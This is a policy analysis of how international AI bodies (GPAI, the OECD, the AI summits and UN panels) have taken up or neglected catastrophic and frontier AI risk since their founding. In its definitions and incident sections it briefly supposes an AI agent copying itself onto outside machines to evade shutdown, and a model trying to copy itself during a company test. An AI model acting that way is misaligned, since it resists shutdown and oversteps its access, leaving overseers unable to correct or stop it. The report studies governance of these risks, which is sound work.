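# How the agendas of international AI initiatives have changed since their founding: GPAI, the OECD, the AI summits and the United Nations

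## What are these initiatives, and what counts as drift?

Governments began to build international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s, and by 2026 there were enough of them to overlap. None can order a company or a state to do anything. Their members write principles, commission reports, run joint projects and issue declarations, which governments endorse at a meeting but which are not legally binding. Four cases matter most: the AI work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the summits that started at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the advisory bodies of the United Nations. The question about each is whether concern over very large-scale harm from the most capable AI has gained or lost ground since its founding.

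### The four cases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, held its first forum on AI in 2016. Three years later its members adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for national policy. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to follow it. States outside the organisation can also adhere, and ten had done so by June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and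 a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of large industrial democracies agreed in 2023.

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society carry out applied projects, while others draft high-level norms. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work and kept its name. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI now has 46 member countries as well as the EU.

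The AI summits have no charter and no fixed membership. Each host government chooses the theme and the guests. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first summit. Some governments also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) listed such institutes or similar ones in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

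The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries and a 12-month term, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created two standing arrangements. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who write a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only civilian AI.

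| Body | Year founded | Members | Stated purpose | Legal force | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI work | 2016; standard adopted 2019 | 38 countries, plus ten outside adherents by June 2025 | Foster innovation and trust in AI while respecting human rights and democratic values | Political commitment only | Recommendation on AI; policy data and analysis |
| GPAI | 2020; merged with OECD work 2024 | 15 at launch; 46 countries and the EU in 2026 | Guide the responsible development and use of AI | None | Expert reports and applied projects |
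| AI summits | 2023 | No fixed members; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley | Manage the risks of frontier AI | None | Declarations |
| UN bodies | 2023 (Advisory Body); 2025 (Panel and Dialogue) | 39 experts, then 40; Dialogue open to all member states | Assess AI's opportunities and risks; discuss its governance | Reports and discussions bind no one | Reports; yearly Dialogue |

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk, loss of control

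Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was an obvious example when governments met at Bletchley, but it no longer is. A promise that governments made about frontier AI in 2023 therefore covers far stronger systems in 2026, even though its wording hasn't changed.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm from AI, through misuse or loss of control. For example, a person with little training could misuse a model by following its step-by-step instructions to make and release a dangerous virus. Hiring software that marks down women also does harm, possibly to many people, but the term does not cover it.

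Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a company gives an AI agent full access to its servers, the agent copies itself onto outside machines, and the engineers who try to shut it down cannot find all the copies. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely or how near such events are, though some believe the outcome could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

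### Drift in a wide and a narrow sense

In this report, institutional drift means any lasting gap between what a body's founders set it up to do and what it later does. A theme that one host favors and the next drops does not count. The term is not a criticism, and it applies to a body that takes up catastrophic risk after years of ignoring it as well as to one that drops the subject.

Political scientists have a more exact vocabulary. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, sort slow change into four types according to what happens to the old rules:

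- Displacement: new rules replace the old ones. In China and Cuba, market institutions compete with state-controlled ones and may slowly overtake them as more people go over to the market.
- Layering: the old rules stay and people add new ones on top or alongside. A school system that introduces vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools, but the vouchers can undermine those schools and their local funding over time.
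- Drift, in the narrow sense: the rules stay the same and their effect changes because the surroundings do. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power in part by neglecting to shift parliamentary seats towards the cities as people moved there.
- Conversion: the rules stay the same and people put them to a new use. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders turned it into a broader community organisation.

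For Mahoney and Thelen, drift requires that the rules stay the same and that someone fails to update them. The wide sense covers all four types of change. It would include GPAI's merger with the OECD if the merger changed what GPAI's experts work on, whereas the narrow sense would exclude the merger because governments rewrote the rules. A commitment to test "frontier" models is closer to what Mahoney and Thelen had in mind, because it means something different once the models can do more, and governments that leave it unchanged have let its effect change.

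The theory also predicts which kind of change is likely, based on whether defenders of the status quo can block change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. Where defenders are strong, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the rules are tight and narrow drift if they are loose. Where defenders are weak, displacement is likely if the rules are tight and conversion if they are loose. The summits have very loose rules, and no past host can veto the next host's agenda, so conversion is the natural guess for them. The OECD Council acts by agreement among its members, any of which can hold out against a rewrite, which points to layering.

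The theory may not apply well to these initiatives. *Gradual institutional change* (2013), a review of the book that set out the theory, notes that its cases are all large institutions, such as the Suharto regime in Indonesia and US Social Security, and asks whether the same results would hold for a university or a company. A summit that exists for only a few days at a time is even less like those cases. Mahoney and Thelen look for change in the gap between a rule and its enforcement, and almost everything about an unenforced declaration falls in that gap. The four types are useful names for what happened at these bodies, but the theory has not yet been shown to explain why it happened.

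### Five signs

One can judge whether a body has drifted by its stated purpose, the content of its outputs, its funding and staff, its participants, and whether anyone follows up on its promises. Each is easy to misread on its own.

An initiative's stated purpose is the easiest thing to check and the easiest to change. In 2022 GPAI's mission was to support "the responsible adoption of AI". GPAI (2026), in the summary of a council meeting in New Delhi, described its core mission as AI that is human-centric, promotes growth and is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Those three adjectives are more likely a stock phrase that has spread than a sign of a turn towards catastrophic risk, since the UN General Assembly used them for the first topic on the Global Dialogue's list. The word "safety" is weak evidence of such a turn anyway, because it can cover many kinds of harm. The UK Government's *AI Safety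 Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants in the Bletchley meeting, acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and included psychological and economic harms under it.

Outputs are better evidence, because someone had to write them and others had to agree to them. But agreed language is often vague enough to fit several worries. When the OECD revised its Recommendation in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. Readers can take that clause to be about loss of control or about a faulty credit-scoring tool, depending on what worries them. They can also wrongly conclude that a body is ignoring a risk, since its staff can do serious work on a risk that its ministers leave out of a communiqué.

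The budgets of these initiatives are small, and they are a fair measure of ambition but not of subject. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", and invited voluntary contributions from donors. A country that joins GPAI today pays €20,000 a year, which would not cover one full-time employee. Host governments also pay much of a summit's cost, but a large bill for a conference centre doesn't show whether there is interest in frontier AI.

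Participation has grown nearly everywhere, and this growth is the easiest sign to misread. GPAI reached 44 member countries in July 2024, by the OECD's count, because the merger brought in every OECD country at once, so the total is not evidence that 44 governments had considered GPAI's agenda and approved of it. The British organisers limited the Bletchley meeting to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. The Government of India's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the February 2026 summit, lists 89 endorsers in the version on an Indian embassy's website: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that India's IT ministry put the total at 91 a few days after the summit. A longer list may mean that more governments care, but it may also mean that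 the text requires less of them, and the number alone cannot distinguish the two.

The remaining test is follow-up, or whether promises were kept, but it is hard to compare across initiatives because some promised more than others. At Bletchley governments resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and anyone can check whether such a network exists. In New Delhi they mostly "took note" of voluntary frameworks, which left little to check. An initiative may therefore have a perfect record because it promised very little. The OECD, unlike the summits, has a duty to report on how countries carry out its Recommendation. However, the committee in charge of the Recommendation writes the report, so it is assessing its own work, and in 2024 it concluded that the Recommendation remained fully relevant. Even a broken promise may not show that an agenda has changed,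 since officials may have run out of money without changing their minds.

When the signs of drift conflict, money, staff and follow-up deserve more weight than wording, because adding "safe and secure" to a mission statement costs a government nothing, while staffing a testing laboratory requires funding.

### The baseline problem

A comparison of the four runs into a difficulty before it starts: their founders did not begin from the same place.

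The UK Government limited the Bletchley summit to two categories of AI risk, misuse and loss of control. In its introduction to the summit, it acknowledged misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as real risks, but left them out because it judged them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. It pointed to work on other harms at the OECD, GPAI, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of European states) and the Hiroshima Process.

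The other three initiatives began with nothing comparable. GPAI's founders set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and also asked the experts to look at COVID-19 (*Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, UK Government, 2020). The OECD's Recommendation raised concerns about jobs, competition, inequality, democracy, privacy and digital security. The UN case is less clear-cut, because the Secretary-General announced the Advisory Body only six days before Bletchley, when frontier AI was already in the news. But the plan for the body dated from 2020 (*Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, United Nations), and its brief was broad, covering "risks, opportunities and international governance" (*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members*, United Nations,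 2023). Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues reached a similar view from the texts in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). They found nearly all of the Bletchley Declaration's general concerns in earlier agreements such as the OECD's, and identified the passages on frontier AI as what set apart the Declaration and the G7 code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process.

So only the summits could lose a focus on frontier risk, while the other bodies could take it on or ignore it. The direction in which a body's agenda moves therefore doesn't reliably show how much the body is doing. Even if the OECD did more about catastrophic risk each year and the summits did less, the summits might still be doing more at the end. A single decision can also change two agendas. If governments moved the subject from the summits to the UN Scientific Panel, it would shrink on the summits' agenda and grow on the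 UN's, even though overall concern was the same.

The summits' starting point depends on which document one uses. The British plan was narrow, though its fifth and last objective was to showcase how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. The Bletchley Declaration, which needed the assent of Brazil, India, Kenya and others, opens with health, education, clean energy and the UN's development goals, and later returns to the digital divide. A summit about access and development is therefore closer to the declaration than to the British plan, from which it differs greatly. It still departs from the declaration, because the agenda that governments set themselves there has two items, both about frontier risk.

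## What was GPAI created to do, and what did it become?

### From panel to partnership

GPAI began as a plan for a scientific panel. On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Quebec, the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an "international study group" on AI. The group would bring together government experts, scientists, business people and civil society to analyse the technology and its consequences independently. By December the two governments had named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and given it a mandate. Under the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports when its members asked for them. The mandate's eight sample themes included privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights, but none concerned catastrophic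 risk.

Journalists immediately compared the plan with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. In December 2018, WIRED's *Canada, France Plan Global Panel to Study the Effects of AI* described the AI panel as "a similar group". The IPCC's scientists summarise the evidence, and governments then negotiate from a shared account of it. The IPCC does not build tools or run pilot schemes. The 2019 plans for the AI panel partly followed this model. Under an outline by the French government, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. A *Nature* editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), urged governments to support the panel and shield it from undue influence.

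Canada and France meant to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019. By May of that year, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the UK, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of* (2019). The United States had not, and the launch was delayed. Lynne Parker, then US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED in January 2020 that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and seemed likely to duplicate the OECD's work on AI.

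The US changed its mind about joining GPAI in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. The US also said the group had changed. Kratsios told the Associated Press that American negotiators had made it clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", in a story the Daily Excelsior ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. In the founding statement of 15 June, which the UK Government published, the members promised to bridge "the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities. They left it to the OECD to guide policy.

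It is unclear how much of this was done to secure American membership. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, also blames the US for the new name, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But WIRED was already using the name "Global Partnership on AI" in January 2020, when the US was still refusing to join, which complicates his account. Canada and France may have dropped "panel" to persuade the US to join. The US role in the change of scope is better documented, because Kratsios took credit for it at the time.

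### Who chose the projects and who paid

Under GPAI's 2022 terms of reference, both governments and experts had a role in choosing projects. Ministers from all member countries met once a year as the Ministerial Council and approved the themes. Experts in the four working groups then proposed projects. A steering committee of six government representatives and six experts put the proposals into a yearly work plan, and the Executive Council, where officials from every member had a seat, approved it. If anyone objected, a two-thirds majority decided.

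The experts made up the Multistakeholder Expert Group. They served as individuals and without pay, and they alone were responsible for what they wrote. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the group had 150 members by late 2023, of whom 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society and 2% from trade unions. The terms of reference excluded national defence from their work.

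GPAI's funding and approvals came through different channels. Members paid for a small secretariat at the OECD in equal, voluntary shares. Canada and France paid for the two centres that supported the experts, one in Montreal (CEIMIA) and one in Paris (at Inria, the French national institute for digital research), and provided the basic yearly budget for projects. More ambitious projects needed a donor.

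By March 2024 the Montreal centre had put more than C$3.5 million of seed money into 28 projects, some its own and some GPAI's, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). The centre had also attracted more than C$7.7 million from elsewhere, most of it in three grants that show what donors wanted. The UK gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts (arrangements for managing data on other people's behalf) and C$2.1 million for a database on carbon neutrality. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it. None of the three grants was for the safety of advanced models.

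### What the experts produced

GPAI's experts delivered 18 projects in 2023 and planned 25 for 2024, 12 of them new. The plan in GPAI's annual report breaks down as follows:

| Working group | Centre | Projects planned for 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Montreal | 5 | Social media governance; AI and the environment; gender inclusion |
| Data governance | Montreal | 2 | Rights over jointly produced data; government as a supplier of data |
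| Future of work | Paris | 6 | Fair work; AI literacy for factory workers; generative AI in medicine |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Paris | 4 | AI in small firms; intellectual property |
| Joint or cross-group | Various | 3 | Registers of public algorithms; safety of generative AI |
| Workshop proposals in search of a funder | None yet | 5 | Access to computing power; audits of developers' safety codes |

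The better results were small and practical. The future-of-work group drew up principles for fair work in AI and applied them at Sama, a company in Kenya and Uganda whose staff label data for AI developers. Pay, contracts, working conditions and worker representation all improved, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*. CEIMIA reports that the responsible-AI group mentored five teams that were struggling to expand their AI systems responsibly. One would hope for such results from a body that helps people apply AI, but not from an assessment panel, which would not have worked with Sama at all.

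The number of deliverables is easier to establish than their influence. CEIMIA counts 34 of the 50 deliverables from its 28 projects as "real-world, applied deliverables", but that is the centre's own classification, and a deliverable can be applied without anyone outside the project using it.

### Generative AI and the SAFE project

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 disrupted GPAI's plans. American members, whose government had once thought GPAI unnecessary, asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The experts held a town hall on 15 May 2023, where members asked about copyright, personal data, discrimination, education and threats to democracy. Less than a week later, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima called on GPAI to run practical projects on generative AI.

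That September GPAI's members and experts met in Montreal to design new projects. The organisers had planned two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change, but they cancelled the climate track because too few people wanted to attend. In the 2024 plan, five of the 25 projects had generative AI or generative models in their titles, but only one of the five, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), was about safety. Three of the others were about jobs and one was about rights over data.

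SAFE was the first GPAI project to cut across all the working groups. One strand, "Mapping AGI Safety Solutions", dealt with artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In December 2023 members chose Tokyo for a third support centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). NICT's *SAFE Project* describes support for SAFE as the centre's "core mission" and gives the aim as assuring the safety of "commercializing generative AI", which is much narrower than preventing catastrophe.

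The project's other strand, on testing models and governing their data, led to the report *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025). Much of it deals with familiar GPAI subjects such as deepfakes, bias and small firms' difficulties in adopting AI. But the foreword describes "tremendous set-backs" in model alignment, control and deception, and mentions that some researchers forecast a point of no return around 2027–2028. The summary addresses loss of control by proposing "defence in depth" against risks from AGI, so that if one safeguard fails another may still hold. The safeguards include simulated attacks on models, tools for inspecting how a model reaches its decisions, and containment and shutdown mechanisms for high-risk systems.

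Neither GPAI's members nor the OECD's approved the report, because the experts had planned it before the two organizations merged, and a notice at the front tells readers not to take it as the members' position. So by 2025 people working under GPAI's name had taken up catastrophic risk, but the evidence here does not show that the member governments had. The report also came after governments had met at Bletchley and Seoul, and Cortés and colleagues present the project as a response to the commitments made there.

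GPAI's experts needed governments' approval for their projects and funding to carry them out, and worries about future systems were hard to turn into applied projects with partners and budgets. A lack of expertise doesn't explain the delay. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was due to co-chair the responsible-AI group at GPAI's launch, Science|Business reported, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a prominent voice on loss of control, was a member of the group in 2023.

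### Wyckoff's diagnosis

Wyckoff attributes GPAI's difficulties to its structure, budget and mission, and expects the merger with the OECD to fix all three. Because Wyckoff once ran the OECD directorate in charge of AI policy, the argument is worth checking against GPAI's own papers, which best support the part about the mission.

Wyckoff argues that the Montreal and Paris centres oversaw all the substantive work, which left other members with little sense of ownership and outsiders, even the OECD, with no clear way to contribute. Formally, however, every member had a say on every work plan, any single member could block a major collaboration with an outside funder, and GPAI's terms of reference invited the OECD into each working group. In practice, Canada and France held the project budget, and the Montreal centre also had national goals. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase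 the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada, and Canadian experts or organisations took an active part in 56% of the projects it supported. Other members would therefore have had some evidence for suspecting that they were helping to pay to promote Canadian AI.

GPAI's budget was small. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Before the merger, each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000, so the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million a year if all 29 had paid. That sum excludes the centres' own funds, so the gap was smaller than it looks. The UK and Singapore together gave the Montreal centre almost C$7 million, so Wyckoff goes too far in claiming that foreign governments found it nearly impossible to fund the centres. But that money was earmarked for particular subjects, so it could not be used to keep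 secretariat staff or start work that no donor had asked for.

According to Wyckoff, confusion over the mission did the most damage. Experts joined expecting to advise on policy, while the US and some large European governments insisted from the outset that the experts' job was to supply practical tools. Both sides could find support in the terms of reference. One paragraph gives GPAI the task of assessing, on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", the evidence on AI's effects. That wording closely follows the IPCC's statement of its own role. Two paragraphs later, the terms say that GPAI should focus on application and leave norms and policy alone. Governments had dropped the plan for a similar panel on AI in 2020, but the terms of reference still included its job description in 2022.

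Wyckoff also sees "a dearth of useful outputs", which is harder to judge. GPAI's experts were clearly busy, and the Sama project did people some good. But Wyckoff compares GPAI with the OECD, whose staff and experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents over the same years. Governments could put all three straight into policy. GPAI's governments had barred its experts from most work of that kind, so the comparison is a little unfair to the experts.

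### The merger with the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was the expiry of an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, so members extended the existing one by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to propose a solution. According to GPAI's concept note *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the group offered two options. GPAI could stay as it was with a secretariat somewhere else, or it could join the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. In March 2024 the members' representatives chose to join. The stated reasons were wider participation, lower costs and less duplication, and did not include frontier AI.

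Members kept the name, the yearly meeting of ministers, and the three centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which their host governments still fund. They gave up the separate secretariat. GPAI's experts and the OECD's existing network merged into a single community, which now has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

The merger also took away some of the experts' independence. Previously they could publish under GPAI's name with a disclaimer. Now a text can carry the GPAI and OECD logos only if the Plenary, where all member governments sit, approves it by consensus. OECD staff draft reports in consultation with experts. Experts and centres may still run projects outside the official programme, but under a separate "affiliated" brand and without money from the partnership's budget. A warning about catastrophic risk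 would now carry much more weight if the Plenary approved it, but any one government could block it.

The 44 countries that took part at the start were the OECD's 38 members and six others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All have the same standing in the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year, and in the ministers' Council. The six non-members do not pay into the OECD's core budget, so they owe a yearly fee of €20,000 instead, less than half the old contribution. They have less say over the partnership's budget, because after the partnership approves it, it becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members adopt. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined.

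The work published since then varies in how official it is. In May 2025 the OECD posted the *2023 GPAI Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025), which came from the old structure, and in September it posted the SAFE report. In October *GPAI Members' AI Strategies* (Montalbine, 2025) compared the members' national plans, but that was the Montreal centre's own work. Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the AI summit there. In May the Montreal centre announced a workshop on tools for responsible AI governance (CEIMIA, *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). "Associated with" is the careful wording one would expect under the rules on affiliated projects.

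These items are a poor measure of the merged partnership, because the reports the Plenary approves carry both logos, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones the OECD would have written anyway.

### Was frontier risk ever GPAI's to lose?

GPAI went through three different kinds of change, the biggest of which came before it was founded. Between 2018 and 2020, governments turned a proposed panel that would guide policy into a partnership without that role. This was not institutional drift, because change in GPAI should be measured from its founding statement of June 2020. For the next three years, its experts did more or less what the founders had asked.

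The turn to generative AI in 2023 was an example of layering, because members added SAFE and the Tokyo centre while the four working groups continued their work on subjects such as small firms and fair work. The merger comes closest to displacement, since new rules on voting, publishing and funding replaced the old ones. The name and the centres survived, but that is not enough to classify the merger as conversion.

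GPAI's work on frontier risk increased slightly over time. The subject was missing from the sample themes of 2018 and the working groups of 2020, and later made up part of one project out of 25.

GPAI arguably deserves a harsher verdict. The panel proposed in 2018 would have had a broad remit that included "scientific and technological advances", and its members could have asked it to assess any risk. Had it existed when ChatGPT came out, governments could have turned to a standing body of scientists several years before the UN Scientific Panel, a later attempt at the same idea. This may be too hopeful, because the panel would have written reports only at its members' request, and in 2019 there was little sign that any of them wanted one on loss of control. Still, the Americans asked for an analysis of generative AI within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and GPAI held a town hall in response.

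## How did frontier risk enter the work of the OECD and the G7?

GPAI's founders left policy guidance to the OECD, whose members had adopted the OECD AI Principles (the 2019 Recommendation) a year earlier. The Principles did not mention frontier AI or loss of control. Both subjects entered the OECD's work from 2023, through a revision of the Principles, a group of outside experts and a reporting scheme that the OECD runs for the G7. The OECD work that discusses catastrophe most openly has the least official standing.

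### Safety in the 2019 Principles

More than 50 experts did the preparatory work for the Principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The fourth principle is about "robustness, security and safety". Under the text in force until the 2024 revision (OECD, 2023), AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety risk". Those who build or run them should keep records that let others trace a system's decisions, and manage risks "including privacy, digital security, safety and bias".

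This is the language of product safety, and governments interpreted it that way. When the OECD looked for laws that prevented unreasonable safety risks, all its examples were rules for self-driving cars, from Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the UK.

The text did not distinguish very capable general models from narrow tools. It also did not provide for shutdown or cover systems that resist correction. The OECD's description of an AI system's life ended with "operation and monitoring" and had no retirement stage. The closest thing to human control was a "capacity for human determination", which the text listed as a safeguard for human rights and democratic values.

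### What governments changed in 2024

The OECD Council first updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 ministers revised the rest:

| Part of the Principles | Before | Main changes in 2024 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Protect natural environments | Adds environmental sustainability | None |
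| 1.2 Rights and values | "Capacity for human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", including against intentional misuse; adds disinformation | Some, through misuse |
| 1.3 Transparency | Foster a general understanding of AI systems | Adds systems' capabilities and limitations, and sources of data | Slight |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | No unreasonable safety risk | Adds security risks, information integrity, and ways to override, repair or decommission systems | Strongest |
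| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for a system's proper functioning | Takes over record-keeping and risk management from 1.4; adds labour and intellectual property rights | Slight |
| 2.1–2.5 Advice to governments | Research, infrastructure, policy, skills, co-operation | Adds open-source tools and rules that work across borders | None |

The clause on overriding and decommissioning is vague, but its origin is fairly clear. The OECD (2024) proposed it in a report to ministers that April, in response to discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems", which it called a key topic at Bletchley and at the coming summits in Korea and France. A concern from the first AI summit therefore reached the OECD's main AI standard within six months.

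Governments left the phrase about losing control out of the standard and settled for broader wording about undue harm and undesired behaviour, asking for mechanisms only "as appropriate". The clause does not specify who should be able to shut a system down or how to check that the shutdown works. It would also be hard to apply to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. According to the OECD, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, presented the revision as a response to "general-purpose and generative AI and their effects on our economies and societies".

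There is little evidence that most governments were asking for more attention to frontier risk. One government wanted more work on whether the Principles could deal with frontier systems. The report to ministers states that most adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI, but a note under the chart lists only seven respondents to that question, when 46 countries had adhered. That is too few to show what the membership thought, so the clause is better evidence of Bletchley's influence on the drafting committee than of a general change of mind.

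The committee's next report on the Principles is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and later reports can be up to ten years apart. Governments may act sooner, as they did in 2023. If they don't, the clause will apply to systems far more capable than any its drafters had seen, which would be drift in Mahoney and Thelen's narrow sense.

### The expert group on AI futures

OECD staff began to look at more extreme possibilities before Bletchley. In April 2023 they formed an Expert Group on AI Futures, co-chaired by Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. In the group's concept note, the OECD (2023) asked for advice on best practices in AI safety and on the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the note, experts broadly agreed that governments should plan for AGI and reduce its risks "well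 ahead of its development".

The description that ministers received a year later said the group was studying generative AI's effects on matters such as innovation, productivity, employment and education, and left out both AGI and AI safety. The omissions may have been for brevity, but they suggest that AGI was easier to raise among experts than in a paper for ministers.

The group began with a survey. Members scored 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about them. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of a September 2023 meeting, staff built scenarios from items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This selection would have excluded a grave risk that experts thought governments could do little about. Some members asked the OECD to make clear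 that low actionability did not mean low priority.

They also disagreed about how much attention safety deserved. One wanted governments to put AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower safety questions, and pointed to the different needs of the Global South. Another argued that safety work was a step towards governments being able to regulate AI at all. They agreed more about how to handle the most dangerous models, saying that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful but that more controlled releases might help.

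By 2024 the group had a list of 38 risks, which it then cut to ten for the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). A summary, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, puts sophisticated cyberattacks first. Three others are also close to catastrophic risk: races between developers, failures in critical systems, and AI whose objectives do not match what people want. The summary warns of "possible catastrophic consequences" from mismatched objectives, but its example is a hiring tool that repeats past discrimination. The other six risks include surveillance, inequality and disinformation. Biological weapons are not on the list. The ten recommended policies include bans on some uses of AI, more money for safety research, and international standards to stop competition from eroding safety.

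So catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the report without being its main subject. That was already a large change from 2019.

### Incidents, thresholds and capabilities

The OECD's work on incidents is more practical. It published definitions of an AI incident and related terms in 2024, and its AI Incidents Monitor tracks cases in real time from news reports around the world. Governments can use the monitor to see which harms are becoming more common. It is less useful for catastrophic risk, where the aim is to act before the first case. Records of near misses would help, but the OECD acknowledges that many incidents never become public. For example, if a model tried to copy itself during a company's internal test, the monitor would not include the attempt unless the news media reported it.

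Risk thresholds are much closer to the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit. A threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer must do something, such as add safeguards or stop. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies had promised to set their own. The OECD held a public consultation on thresholds that closed in September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It also surveyed its network of experts. *Projects*, a web page by the OECD contributor Eunseo Choi, lists a panel on frontier AI thresholds organised with the UK AI Safety Institute.

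The survey drew responses from 166 experts, and 45 people took part in the consultation. In a summary of the preliminary results, the OECD (2025) reported agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. But respondents saw no reliable way to estimate the risks or measure what models can do, and they disagreed about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Some experts who discussed the results said that how much risk a society will tolerate is a value judgment, while the level of risk is partly a matter of measurement. The exercise did not set a threshold, but it clarified what a good one would need.

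The experts discussed these results at a meeting in November 2024, where they also considered projects for 2025. Yuko Harayama, head of GPAI's Tokyo centre, proposed work on AI agents, "red lines" for high-risk industries and systems that are safe by design. The experts welcomed the proposals but decided that their strength was in scenarios, which should cover the full range of developments, not only risks. This was a sensible division of labour, though it moved the group away from advising governments on what to forbid.

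Scenarios require a way to describe what AI can do. In 2025 the OECD released a trial set of capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and robotics. They measure general abilities and have no separate scale for helping someone make a virus, breaking into computers or evading shutdown. The OECD recommends them for questions such as which teaching tasks AI might change, and a later OECD paper (2026) uses them to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI.

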